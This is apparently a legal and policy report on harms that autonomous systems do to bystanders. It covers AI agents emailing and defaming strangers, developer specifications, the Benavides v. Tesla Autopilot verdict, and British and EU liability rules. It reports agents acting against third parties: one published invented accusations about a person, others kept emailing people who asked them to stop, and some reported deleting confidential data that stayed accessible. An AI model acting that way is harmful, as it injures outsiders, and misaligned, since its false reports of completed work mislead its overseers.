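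Willison objected mainly that no human had reviewed the emails. Review would be valuable partly because it takes time. People usually spend longer writing a thank-you letter than the recipient spends reading it, which limits how many strangers they can bother, and agents remove that limit. Reviewing drafts is much easier than the job Uber gave its safety driver, since a draft can wait until someone has read it. Reviewers may still get bored and approve everything, so review works best if the agent writes to few people.

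A later case made more work for the people affected. In May 2026, Willison (2026) described an agent running a business that often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change its own mistaken orders. It also sent a submission to the police, who returned it for revision. Unlike the suppliers, the police had not chosen to deal with the business, and they could hardly ignore a submission the way Pike could ignore an email.

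### How these harms compare with injury

An unwanted email might take 30 seconds to read and delete, a loss no court would compensate, but the total across many recipients can be large. Shambaugh wrote that OpenClaw, the free software behind Rathbun, was already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers. If 100,000 such agents each sent ten unwanted messages a day, strangers would lose more than 8,000 hours daily. Safety limits based on the risk to the most exposed individual would not account for this loss, because no individual loses much.

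Damage to a reputation is different because it falls on one person and can last for years. Shambaugh worries that an employer's AI system might one day find the post and describe him as a prejudiced hypocrite. There is no sign that this has happened, but he might never find out if it did, whereas a pedestrian hit by a car knows about the injury.

The loss of privacy often comes from combining facts that were already public. Pike's address was available to anyone who knew the trick, and Rathbun's research on Shambaugh used material from the open internet. Getting an agent to delete such information may also be difficult. *Agents of Chaos* found that some agents reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible. Because the researchers were trying to make agents fail, the study shows that this can happen but not how often.

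The financial losses in these cases were mostly indirect, such as the time suppliers spent correcting orders. Blackmail could cost people much more. Rathbun did not demand money, but an agent that can research a stranger and publish an accusation already has most of the abilities needed for blackmail.

These harms are usually less serious than physical injury and easier to repair, but that alone does not justify less caution, because precautions are also much less burdensome here. A car that brakes for every doubtful object may cause a crash, whereas holding a blog post overnight for approval barely inconveniences its operator.

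### What developers say they owe to outsiders

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes Claude's "principals" from people whose *interests* Claude should give weight to, such as third parties in a conversation. Principals are those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing it.

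Van Rossum was not a principal under this scheme, so Claude did not have to follow his "Stop" as an instruction. A considerate agent would still have stopped, because the message was strong evidence about his interests. The constitution also generally ranks avoiding harmful actions above being helpful to principals. Anthropic published the constitution about four weeks after the email to Pike, so the AI Village was not a test of it.

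OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address, which describes Rathbun's situation well. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI wants its models to consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions and the circumstances of those affected, and to follow relevant social norms. An earlier edition (OpenAI, 2025) treated spreading damaging falsehoods about a person as the same type of error as giving the wrong dose of a medicine.

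*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the new edition moves the duty to control and communicate side effects from the "root" level, which users cannot override, to the "user" level, which they can. This may weaken the protection for bystanders, though the practical difference may be small because users could already permit many side effects. The change is still wrong in principle, because the user who waives the duty is not the person who suffers the side effect.

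OpenAI kept root-level protections against exposing private information and breaking the law. It also added a root-level rule that models must treat side effects as real, even in what looks like a test, unless explicitly told otherwise. That rule would suit the AI Village, where agents in an experiment emailed people who were not part of it.

Strangers cannot enforce either document. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports OpenAI's acknowledgment that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude. The documents also do not cover agents that run on other developers' models, including models that anyone can download.

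### What the law already requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that deal directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A narrower California law forbids using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote.

Disclosure would not have prevented either incident. The email to Pike carried a notice that it came from an AI system, and Shambaugh knew that Rathbun was an agent when he closed its request. Disclosure lets people know they are dealing with an AI system but gives them no chance to refuse. American spam law would probably not have helped Pike either, because it mainly covers commercial messages.

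Defamation law fits Shambaugh's case better. In the United States, a private person must generally show that someone published a false and damaging statement of fact about them and was at least negligent in doing so. Much of Rathbun's post speculated about Shambaugh's motives, which a court might treat as protected opinion. The invented details would be a stronger basis for a claim if they were damaging enough.

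A court would also have to decide who was at fault for a post that perhaps no human wrote or read. Software cannot be sued because it is not a legal person. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for wrong advice from its chatbot and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That case concerned a company and its customer, so it is only a partial guide to what a hobbyist owes a stranger.

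An operator has far more control over an agent than an employer has over a subordinate, because the operator can switch the agent off at any moment, limit which accounts it can use or require approval before it publishes anything. A comment from Rathbun's account had this backwards when it argued that operators deserve less blame than employers because an employer can retrain or dismiss a subordinate, while an operator can only add a note to the agent's instructions. An operator who tells an agent to blog without supervision and then doesn't read the blog seems to have failed to take reasonable care, at least once the agent writes about named people.

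Even a strong legal claim is of little use if the victim cannot find the person to sue. Setting up an OpenClaw agent requires no registration, and American law generally does not hold platforms liable for what their users post. A victim can sue an unnamed defendant and ask a court to order the platform to hand over account details, but this is expensive and the details may be false. European data-protection law can give people the right to have information about them erased, but they still need to know whom to ask.

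The AI Village's emails named the project and gave its web address, and the organisers changed the rules within about a day of the email to Pike. Shambaugh had to appeal publicly for Rathbun's operator to come forward. Shambaugh wants laws that make operators liable for their agents, make agents traceable to their owners, and require platforms to enforce these rules.

Traceability is a problem for people who have good reasons to publish anonymously. Platforms could lessen the problem by keeping agent operators' verified contact details private and releasing them only under a court order. Malicious operators would still lie or use stolen identities, but careless ones would be much easier to reach, and a platform could forward complaints without revealing who they were.

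## Benavides v. Tesla and liability to bystanders

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a crash that killed one bystander and badly injured another. It was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal accident involving Tesla's Autopilot, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. The driver therefore has much the same job as Uber's safety driver in Tempe, but without the training.

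The jury put most of the blame on the driver but still held Tesla liable. Tesla has appealed, and its arguments show how much of American product law assumes that the injured person bought or used the product.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot limited its own speed there to 45 mph, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph (100 km/h). He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a stop sign where the road ended at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides died and Angulo survived with severe injuries.

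The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, lists the facts that both sides accepted before trial. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but gave no audible warning of them and did not brake. McGee would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet (305 metres), or about 11 seconds at his speed.

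McGee had owned the car for three months, during which Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. Tesla calls such a lockout a "strikeout". He often got around it by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and switching Autopilot on again. On his last trip he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. The owner's manual said Autosteer, the steering function, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let him use it on Card Sound Road.

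Tesla's car had already detected that McGee was inattentive, so Tesla could have imposed a longer lockout just by changing a rule in the software, whereas Uber needed to check recordings to detect inattention.

### The verdict and the appeal

Benavides's estate and Angulo made four claims against Tesla. Before trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. She let the jury decide whether the car's design was defective and whether Tesla's warnings were inadequate. She also let the plaintiffs seek punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. Fortune (2025) quotes her finding that a reasonable jury could conclude that Tesla had acted "in reckless disregard of human life".

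The jury assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. The table breaks down the award. The estate's total is calculated from Tesla's share.

| | Jury's total | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides's death | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| All compensation | $129 million | $42.6 million |
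| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.6 million |

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in a decision made public on 20 February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. On 9 July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief on Tesla's side, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. A coalition led by the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, filed another the same day. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

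Much of the money depends on how Florida's cap on punitive damages is calculated. The state generally limits them to three times the compensatory damages. Bloom calculated the cap from the full $129 million, which would allow up to $387 million. Tesla and its supporters calculate it from Tesla's $42.6 million share. They also argue that the US Constitution limits punitive damages here to no more than that share.

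| Result of the appeal | Tesla would owe |
|---|---|
| The judgment stands | $242.6 million |
| Punitive damages of three times Tesla's share | $170.3 million |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | $85.1 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.6 million |
| Tesla wins on liability | Nothing |

Tesla's side has the better argument about the cap. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) cites a 2023 tobacco case in which Florida's Supreme Court measured punitive damages against the defendant's share after the reduction for fault. It adds that under Bloom's approach, a company 1 per cent responsible for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages.

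Tesla also has a serious argument against awarding any punitive damages. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court refused to allow them in a case over another fatal Autopilot crash, because the system was state of the art, met industry standards and came with repeated warnings. Federal judges applying Florida law normally have to follow such a decision. The man killed in *Banner* was driving the Tesla and could have heeded the warnings, whereas Benavides never received any. But punitive damages depend mainly on how badly the company behaved, so the award may be overturned despite this difference.

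### How comparative fault treats a driver and a bystander

Comparative fault divides responsibility, and therefore damages, by each party's share of the blame. Suppose McGee had also suffered injuries worth $10 million and sued Tesla, and the jury had divided the blame in the same way. Some states would reduce his damages by his 67 per cent share, leaving him $3.3 million. Most would give him nothing because he was mainly to blame, as Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* explains. Florida followed the first rule at the time of the crash but switched to the second for most cases in 2023.

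Benavides and Angulo had no such fault to reduce their claims. They were standing beside a vehicle parked off the road and could not reasonably have done anything to make the crash less likely. A bystander with $10 million in damages could therefore claim the whole amount, $3.3 million from Tesla and $6.7 million from McGee.

The victims were bystanders, which helps explain why the case reached a verdict against Tesla. Marquette Law School notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's own driver. In those cases, a company can often avoid paying anything if it convinces the jury that the driver was mostly responsible. When the victim is a bystander, the same argument only reduces the company's share of the damages.

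That reduction can still hurt the bystander. McGee's share of the compensation was about $86.4 million, which few individuals could pay. He had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial, and they cannot collect the rest of his share from Tesla. Some states let a blameless victim recover everything from any one defendant, who must then pursue the others for their shares. Florida has mostly abolished that rule, so the victim bears the loss if the most blameworthy person has little money or insurance.

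Bystanders can also be at fault. If a jury found a pedestrian 30 per cent to blame for a collision because she crossed outside a crosswalk, as Elaine Herzberg did in Tempe, her damages would fall by 30 per cent. A company may therefore pay less when its machine hits a jaywalker, even though the machine should be designed to avoid jaywalkers. Starship and Avride have both blamed the people suing them over collisions with their robots.

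A robotaxi has no driver to take two-thirds of the blame, as McGee did. The company would have to defend its own vehicle or blame the pedestrian.

### Tesla's case against the verdict

Tesla (2025) argues first that McGee was the only cause of the crash. His foot was on the accelerator, and the car detected his hands on the wheel continuously for the last 20 seconds. He had driven through that junction dozens of times, and each time the car had stopped only because he braked. He admitted that watching the road was his job. Other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot, and the plaintiffs' own experts conceded that McGee's phone might have distracted him in any car.

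Tesla also denies that the design was defective. Florida juries must judge a product by the state of the art when it was made, and the plaintiffs criticised the car for lacking three features:

- **Limits on where Autopilot would work.** More than 70 models had driver assistance in 2019, and only the Cadillac CT-6 restricted it by location. Cadillac's system was meant for driving with no hands on the wheel, so it needed tighter limits.
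- **A camera to check the driver's attention.** Only four models had one. The usual method was to detect hands on the wheel, as Tesla did.
- **Automatic braking for objects outside the lane.** No car had it. Emergency braking was designed for the rear of a vehicle directly ahead, and a broader system might have braked for hazards that did not exist and caused rear-end collisions.

Tesla says the car had identified the Tahoe only in "shadow mode", which collects data for developing future features and cannot operate the brakes. The company tested the best-rated cars of 2019 and found that none would have avoided the crash at McGee's speed. It also argues that nobody can tell which of the plaintiffs' theories the jury accepted, so the court must order a new trial if any one of them fails.

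The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's brief concentrates on incentives. The plaintiffs claimed that Tesla's car needed these three features because it had Autopilot, not that every car needed them. A manufacturer could therefore reduce its liability by leaving out driver assistance, even if the technology would prevent more crashes than it caused. The Chamber calls this result an "innovation tax". It also warns that, in hindsight, jurors may treat a feature that is ordinary at the time of trial as one that was obviously necessary years earlier. Almost any safety device, including the seat belt, may make a few people more reckless, and the Chamber thinks engineers and regulators are better placed than juries to weigh such effects.

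These arguments are strongest on braking. A jury should not find a car defective for failing to do what no car could do, particularly while the driver was pressing the accelerator. The arguments are weaker on the other two features, which were already on sale. The Cadillac was unusual, but Tesla put almost the same limit on where to use Autosteer in its own manual and left the driver to observe it.

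Causation is harder for the plaintiffs. A location limit would have switched Autopilot off but would not have stopped McGee from speeding. The plaintiffs argued that he had become complacent because he thought the car would help him. He testified that he expected it to avoid crashes and to stop for a parked car. The theory is plausible, because a driver who has to steer has more reason to look up after a second or two, but nobody can prove what McGee would have done. A one-third share of responsibility fairly reflects that doubt.

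The Chamber's point about incentives also has an answer. A manufacturer worried by the verdict can make lockouts last longer or confine the system to the roads named in the manual instead of dropping driver assistance. Those changes are much cheaper than abandoning a feature that customers pay for. If Autopilot makes most drivers safer but makes a few more reckless, somebody has to pay for the harm those few cause, and Benavides and Angulo were not benefiting from the system.

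Finally, Tesla complains that the plaintiffs inflamed the jury by accusing the company of hiding crash data. In its August 2025 motion, Tesla said the court had found no bad faith and no harm to the plaintiffs' case. Two months later, according to Electrek, Bloom sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, after a researcher recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. The sanctions don't settle whether the jury should have heard the accusation. They do show the difficulty for a bystander suing over software, who depends on logs that the defendant holds, as the woman under the Cruise robotaxi did.

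### Elmore and the right of bystanders to sue

In the nineteenth century, a person injured by a badly made product could usually sue only the seller they had bought it from. American courts dropped that limit for negligence claims after 1916. In the 1960s they also adopted strict liability for products, under which the injured person must prove that the product was defective but not that anyone was careless. This rule grew out of the law of warranties, which are promises to a buyer, so it was unclear whether it protected people who had not bought the product.

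California's Supreme Court settled the matter for that state in 1969. Sandra Elmore was driving a nearly new Rambler station wagon when a witness saw heavy sparks beneath it. It swerved across the road and hit a car driven by Anna Waters. An engineer testified that the drive shaft had probably come loose, and that neither normal wear nor anything Elmore did would explain this after fewer than 2,800 miles. Both women sued the manufacturer and the dealer. The trial judge stopped the case before it reached the jury, and the Supreme Court unanimously reversed.

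In *Elmore v. American Motors Corp*, Justice Peters (1969) reasoned that strict liability exists to shift the cost of injuries from people who are powerless to protect themselves to the companies that sell defective products. The law imposes this liability regardless of what the seller has promised, so it should not matter that the company had promised Waters nothing. Peters added that bystanders should, if anything, have greater protection than users, because a buyer can inspect a car and choose a reputable manufacturer and dealer, while Waters could do neither for the car coming towards her.

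To decide the case, the court only had to give bystanders the same protection as users, because a loose drive shaft is a defect no matter whom it injures. Most American courts have since given bystanders the same rights as users, but no more. Cochran (1993) argues in *Dangerous Products and Injured Bystanders* that equal treatment still leaves bystanders worse off, because several of the rules were made for buyers.

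### Warnings and expectations that miss the bystander

The problem is clearest in the law on warnings. Tesla counts one audible and four visual warnings to McGee in the 75 seconds before the crash. One visual alert came 1.65 seconds before impact, and the other warnings came at least 66 seconds before it. A visual alert does little for a driver looking at the floor. None of the warnings reached Benavides or Angulo, and even a perfect dashboard warning protects people outside the car only if the driver obeys it.

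Florida courts generally reject a claim about an inadequate warning if the user never read it, since better wording would have made no difference. McGee had not read the manual. That is a sensible reason to reject a claim by him, because he could have read it, but it also defeats the bystander's claim because of someone else's carelessness. The rule that manufacturers need not warn of obvious dangers has a similar effect. The danger of driving without looking was obvious to McGee, but Benavides could not have known that McGee was looking for his phone.

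The causal logic still holds, because a warning that nobody reads cannot prevent a crash. The better conclusion is that manufacturers should treat warnings as a last resort where strangers are at risk, in line with European machinery law.

Assumption of risk applies even less well to bystanders. Under this doctrine, people who knowingly and voluntarily accept a danger lose some or all of their right to damages. Everyone standing near a road knows that cars crash, but if that general knowledge counted as acceptance, no pedestrian could recover damages from a driver.

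Under the consumer-expectations test, one of two tests Florida uses for defective design, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. If every buyer understood that Autopilot might steer an inattentive driver into a parked car, the design would pass this test, even though a person standing beside the parked car had not agreed to the risk. The better buyers understand a danger to bystanders, the weaker the bystanders' claims become. Cochran accepts that the test may be fair to buyers, who can inspect a product and may have paid less for a riskier design, but sees no reason to apply it to bystanders.

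The risk-utility test works better for bystanders because it compares the design with a reasonable alternative and counts foreseeable harm to everyone, including people outside the car. But the plaintiff usually needs expensive experts to show that a safer design was feasible, and a large benefit to drivers can outweigh a serious risk to a few bystanders. If no safer design was available, the bystander usually gets nothing from the manufacturer.

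### Quinn v. GE and the bystander who was never there

An April 2026 decision shows how far a non-user's claim can extend. Jo Ann Allen's husband spent 18 months in the 1960s insulating equipment at a Maryland power station, including two turbines made by General Electric (GE). The insulation contained asbestos, and because the workers had nowhere to change, he came home in dusty clothes. Allen shook them out and washed them every other day. She never visited the power station, but she later developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, and died.

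GE argued that a bystander is someone present when and where a product is in use, which would have excluded Allen. Plaintiffs who claim a defective design must prove that the product was defective when sold, was unreasonably dangerous, reached the user substantially unchanged and caused the injury. A court in Washington, DC, asked Maryland's Supreme Court whether someone in Allen's position also had to prove that GE owed her a duty. In *Quinn v. GE*, Justice Watts (2026) answered no, reasoning that plaintiffs must prove duty in claims about negligence and warnings, while a design claim concerns the product itself.

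The court did not find GE liable, and it limited its answer to household members exposed to asbestos through a worker's clothing. It also declined to define "bystander". But its reasoning would help other people whom a product injures at a distance. The bus passengers in Tallinn, for example, never touched the delivery robot that made their driver brake. Under GE's definition they might count as bystanders only because they were nearby, even though being nearby has little to do with why they were hurt.

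### The case for liability without a defect

Allen's family still had to prove that the insulation was defective, and Benavides's estate had to prove the same about the Tesla. Cochran argues that bystanders should sometimes recover from the manufacturer of a dangerous product even if it is not defective. His best candidates are products that most people do not use, such as snowmobiles. Their makers and buyers expose other people to a danger that those people do not impose in return. If the victims bear the cost of their injuries, the product's price is too low because it leaves out part of the harm.

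The idea of an unreturned danger comes largely from the legal scholar George Fletcher. In "Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory" (1972), he argued that victims have a right to compensation for harm from a *nonreciprocal* risk, meaning one greater in degree and different in kind from the risks they impose on the defendant. In his view, they have no such right if the defendant had a good excuse, such as compulsion.

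Fletcher's standard example is aviation. Two pilots in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so neither should be liable to the other without fault. A homeowner below endangers neither of them, and should recover damages if a plane falls on the house, however carefully the pilot flew. In Fletcher's view, the social value of aviation may justify letting planes fly, but it doesn't justify making the homeowner pay for the damage.

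American law has a narrower rule for "abnormally dangerous" activities, of which blasting with explosives is the usual example. Under the modern version, summarised in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, strict liability applies to activities that are not in "common usage" and that create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Driving a car is exempt because it is in common usage, as are the electricity cables and gas pipes that run through almost every town, even though only a few companies operate them.

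Fletcher's argument partly explains the exception. When nearly everybody drives, the risks roughly cancel out over time and each person also benefits. The argument works less well for people who never drive, including all children.

### A robotaxi and a delivery robot under both tests

A robotaxi imposes a nonreciprocal risk on pedestrians, because it can kill them and they can do little more than damage it. Most pedestrians also drive or ride in cars at other times, so the risks between them and other motorists even out. This doesn't happen with Waymo, because a company is never a pedestrian. Fletcher's principle therefore supports compensating pedestrians without proof of fault or defect. The argument fails for human drivers, because they and robotaxis endanger each other, and human drivers are the more dangerous according to Waymo's figures.

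However, applying the principle only to robotaxis would be odd. An ordinary car poses more risk to a pedestrian than a robotaxi does, and the pedestrian poses no more risk to the car in return. Anyone who accepts Fletcher's argument for robotaxis should accept it for human motorists too, at least when they hit pedestrians.

The rule on abnormally dangerous activities would probably not cover a robotaxi. Courts have long refused to treat careful driving as abnormally dangerous, and it would be hard to justify a different answer for a car that injures fewer people. The rule also requires that the activity not be in common usage, and whether robotaxis meet that condition depends on how the activity is described. Driving is common, but driving with nobody at the wheel is still confined to some cities. The company would win on the first condition either way, because both must be met.

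By contrast, delivery robots are not in common usage in most places, so the exception would not protect their operators. But a robot like Avride's has less kinetic energy at full speed than an adult jogging, and a court is unlikely to find that it poses a highly significant risk. The claim would be more plausible, though still doubtful, for the much heavier and faster robots that Pennsylvania allows.

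The robot is also a borderline case under Fletcher's test. The pedestrian imposes almost no risk on it, but people who share a pavement already accept small risks from joggers, prams and dogs. One slow robot adds little to these risks, but a fleet that passes the same person every few minutes adds more, and the company alone decides how many to send. A delivery drone fits the theory much better than either machine, because the family under its route is in the same position as Fletcher's homeowner.

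Under the present rule, American courts are therefore unlikely to compensate bystanders when there was no fault or defect, except perhaps when the machine is unusually dangerous. State legislatures would have to create a right to such compensation, and some are under pressure to reduce companies' liability instead. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again.

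### Would strict liability delay safer machines?

The Chamber directed its warning about innovation at the Tesla verdict, but the warning applies more strongly to liability without a defect. Human drivers generally pay only for crashes they cause through negligence. If an automated car's operator had to pay for every injury, it could owe more than a human driver would, even if its car were safer.

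The following example assumes that human drivers are liable for 60 of every 100 injuries and that each injury costs the same. The last row uses Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes.

| Vehicle and rule | Injuries over the same distance | Injuries paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, liable for negligence | 100 | 60 |
| Automated cars 20% safer, liable for every injury | 80 | 80 |
| Automated cars 82% safer, liable for every injury | 18 | 18 |

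The objection is therefore sound for a car that is only slightly safer than human drivers. Such a car would prevent 20 injuries, but its operator would pay a third more in damages than human drivers would, and might keep it off the road. The objection hardly applies to a much safer car. If human drivers are liable for 60 per cent of injuries, an operator under strict liability pays more than they would only if its car causes more than 60 per cent as many injuries as they do.

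A rule limited to pedestrians would cost even less. Waymo reported seven injury crashes with pedestrians in 271.3 million miles. At an average of $1 million per crash, compensation would come to about 2.6 cents a mile, or 13 cents on a five-mile ride. A single judgment the size of Tesla's would add about 90 cents a mile over the same distance. Very large awards therefore threaten a safe operator more than a duty to pay every injured pedestrian does. A legislature worried about delay could limit punitive damages to cases of proven recklessness without making each victim prove a defect.

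Liability for every injury would also affect how much a company drives. Under a negligence rule, a carefully driven empty mile adds nothing to the damages the operator expects to pay, but under strict liability each mile adds a small amount, which gives the operator a reason to cut empty trips. Cochran argues more generally that companies take more worthwhile precautions when they bear the cost of injuries.

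New companies would have more trouble than Waymo getting affordable insurance. A delivery-robot start-up has little mileage from which an insurer could estimate its risk, so its premiums might be high even if its robots were safe, and that could delay some useful machines. But if the company has no insurance, a pedestrian injured by one of its robots may collect nothing, whatever the liability rule. This is one reason British law has the insurer of an automated car pay first.

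## The British and European rules on who pays

Under British law, the insurer of an automated car pays an injured pedestrian first and then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The pedestrian does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. The European Union has no equivalent rule for automated cars, but from 9 December 2026 its revised law on defective products will give people injured by robots or software a stronger claim against the manufacturer.

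### A named company behind every car

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State for Transport may authorise a vehicle to drive itself on British roads only if it can travel safely and legally without a human controlling or monitoring it. The Act requires an acceptably safe standard of driving and an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law.

Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", probably the company that made the car or its software. This company must keep the vehicle up to the required standard, according to *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), the government's guidance for local authorities. If nobody sits in the driving seat, a licensed operator must also detect and deal with problems during the journey. One company may do both jobs. The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to falsify safety information or withhold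 it from the regulator, which is close to what Cruise did in 2023.

Under the Act, passengers are not responsible for how the car drives, and neither is a person in the driving seat while the car is driving itself. But a safety driver in a test car is still responsible because the car depends on them, so the Act would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver convicted after Uber's crash in Tempe.

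Much of the Act is not yet in force. The government intends to implement it fully in the second half of 2027. Until then, ministers can approve self-driving vehicles for pilot services by listing them under an older law, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*.

### The "careful and competent" standard

The 2024 Act requires the Secretary of State to publish safety principles with two aims. The first, described in the government's *Explanatory Notes* (2024), is that automated vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The second is that British roads should be safer with the vehicles than without them.

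A fleet that drove better than the average motorist but worse than a careful one would probably make the roads safer and still fall short of the standard. Even if its cars drove as well as a careful person, a fleet could make the roads more dangerous by adding enough miles without passengers or replacing enough walks and bus trips.

The government published ten draft principles in June 2026 in a consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), and does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. The draft requires cars to be equivalent to careful and competent drivers, although the Act would have allowed a higher standard. The draft's standard is still stricter than a comparison with average drivers, who include drunk, tired and distracted people.

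In an earlier consultation, 56 per cent of respondents supported the "careful and competent" standard and 39 per cent opposed it. Some critics thought it too low for a machine that never gets tired. The government replies that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that inventing one would make Britain's rules differ from a planned United Nations regulation and delay the safety benefits. The concern about delay is reasonable, but a car with sensors on every side can detect people whom a careful human driver would miss, and a standard that only requires it to match that driver gives its maker little reason to use that advantage fully.

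The draft describes behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, and sets no numerical target for crashes. British pilots will be too small to test such a target. Fifteen cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would cover 750,000 miles. At the rate in Waymo's American benchmark, human drivers would have about three injury crashes over that distance, so even a year without any would be weak evidence that the cars had met a target.

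Two of the principles matter especially to bystanders:

- **Safer roads for all.** Automated vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This partly adopts Koopman and Widen's objection to judging cars by average risk alone, although "disproportionate" leaves room for some increase.
- **Fair comparisons.** Where developers compare their cars with human drivers, they should use British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, in similar places. Waymo's comparison with ordinary American traffic would not be enough.

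None of the ten principles expressly covers what a car should do after it hits someone. The closest is a general aim to minimise harm when a risk arises. Given the Cruise crash, it would be worth adding a principle that the car should stay still until someone has checked underneath it.

### Permits and the London robotaxis

Britain opened a separate permit scheme for automated passenger services on 15 May 2026. *The Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026* allow permits of up to five years. For the pilot period, the Department for Transport plans permits of about 12 to 18 months, according to its *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026). A taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London (TfL). If the authority does not reply within six weeks, the law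 treats it as having consented.

The government can suspend or withdraw a permit if several of a company's vehicles commit the same or similar traffic infractions. That rule would suit a fault like the one Waymo's vehicles had around school buses, because it treats the fleet as a whole. The government can also act if a company made a false statement of fact in its application, even unknowingly. In an urgent case, it can suspend the permit before hearing the company's arguments.

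For pilots without a safety driver, the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) limits remote assistance to advice. The department also expects companies to report safety-related events, such as collisions, within 24 hours of learning about them.

Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London's first public robotaxi service on 3 September 2026, with authorisation for 15 supervised cars, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Uber, Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service*. TfL licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles rather than under the new permits, so a licensed driver must sit at the wheel and remains legally responsible throughout the trip. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reported on 4 September that no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the driverless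 permit process.

When the London Assembly Transport Committee published *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) in October, companies still hoped to start driverless services in London before the end of the year. But TfL had published neither its guidance on giving consent nor a date for it. The committee was also unconvinced that safety results from American cities would apply to London's more complex streets.

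### How the insurer pays first

Under section 2 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a road or in another public place, its insurer is liable for any resulting death, injury or damage to other people's property. If a public body lawfully runs the vehicle without insurance, the body is liable as its owner.

British motor insurers already had to pay most judgments against the drivers they covered, but the victim first had to show that a driver was negligent. That would be difficult if the car had no driver and the only evidence of a mistake was in its software. Under the 2018 Act, the victim has to show only that the car caused the accident. The insurer pays the victim and can then claim from anyone else who would have been liable, such as the manufacturer. It may still need to prove a defect or negligence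 to do so, but it has more money and expertise than most pedestrians.

Two other provisions help bystanders. If the car's owner tampered with the software or failed to install a critical update, the policy may exclude the owner's injuries. It cannot exclude a pedestrian's injuries, so the insurer must pay the pedestrian and then seek repayment from the owner. The Act also covers accidents that the vehicle only partly caused, and treats causally related accidents as one. In the San Francisco crash, a human driver threw a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. Under the British rule, she could have claimed from the robotaxi's insurer even though the other driver had fled.

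This protection applies only to vehicles on the government's list, and only when they do not need a human to monitor them. A pedestrian hit by one of Wayve's supervised cars in London would therefore have to make an ordinary negligence claim. If a private car can switch between human and automated driving, the victim must also find out which was in control. The law firm DWF's *Clearing the road ahead* argues that time-stamped vehicle data will be essential for this.

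The meaning of "caused" is also uncertain. Suppose a man runs out from behind a van and the car brakes as well as any car could. In a physical sense the car caused his injuries, but the insurer could argue that he was the sole cause of the accident. Neither the Act nor the courts have yet settled the point. If the courts accept the insurer's argument, victims may have to argue about how well the car drove, which the Act was meant to spare them.

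### The new European product law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules on defective products. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 moved this date forward by a day. Products from before then stay under the old rules, so people injured by two identical robots on the same pavement could have different claims.

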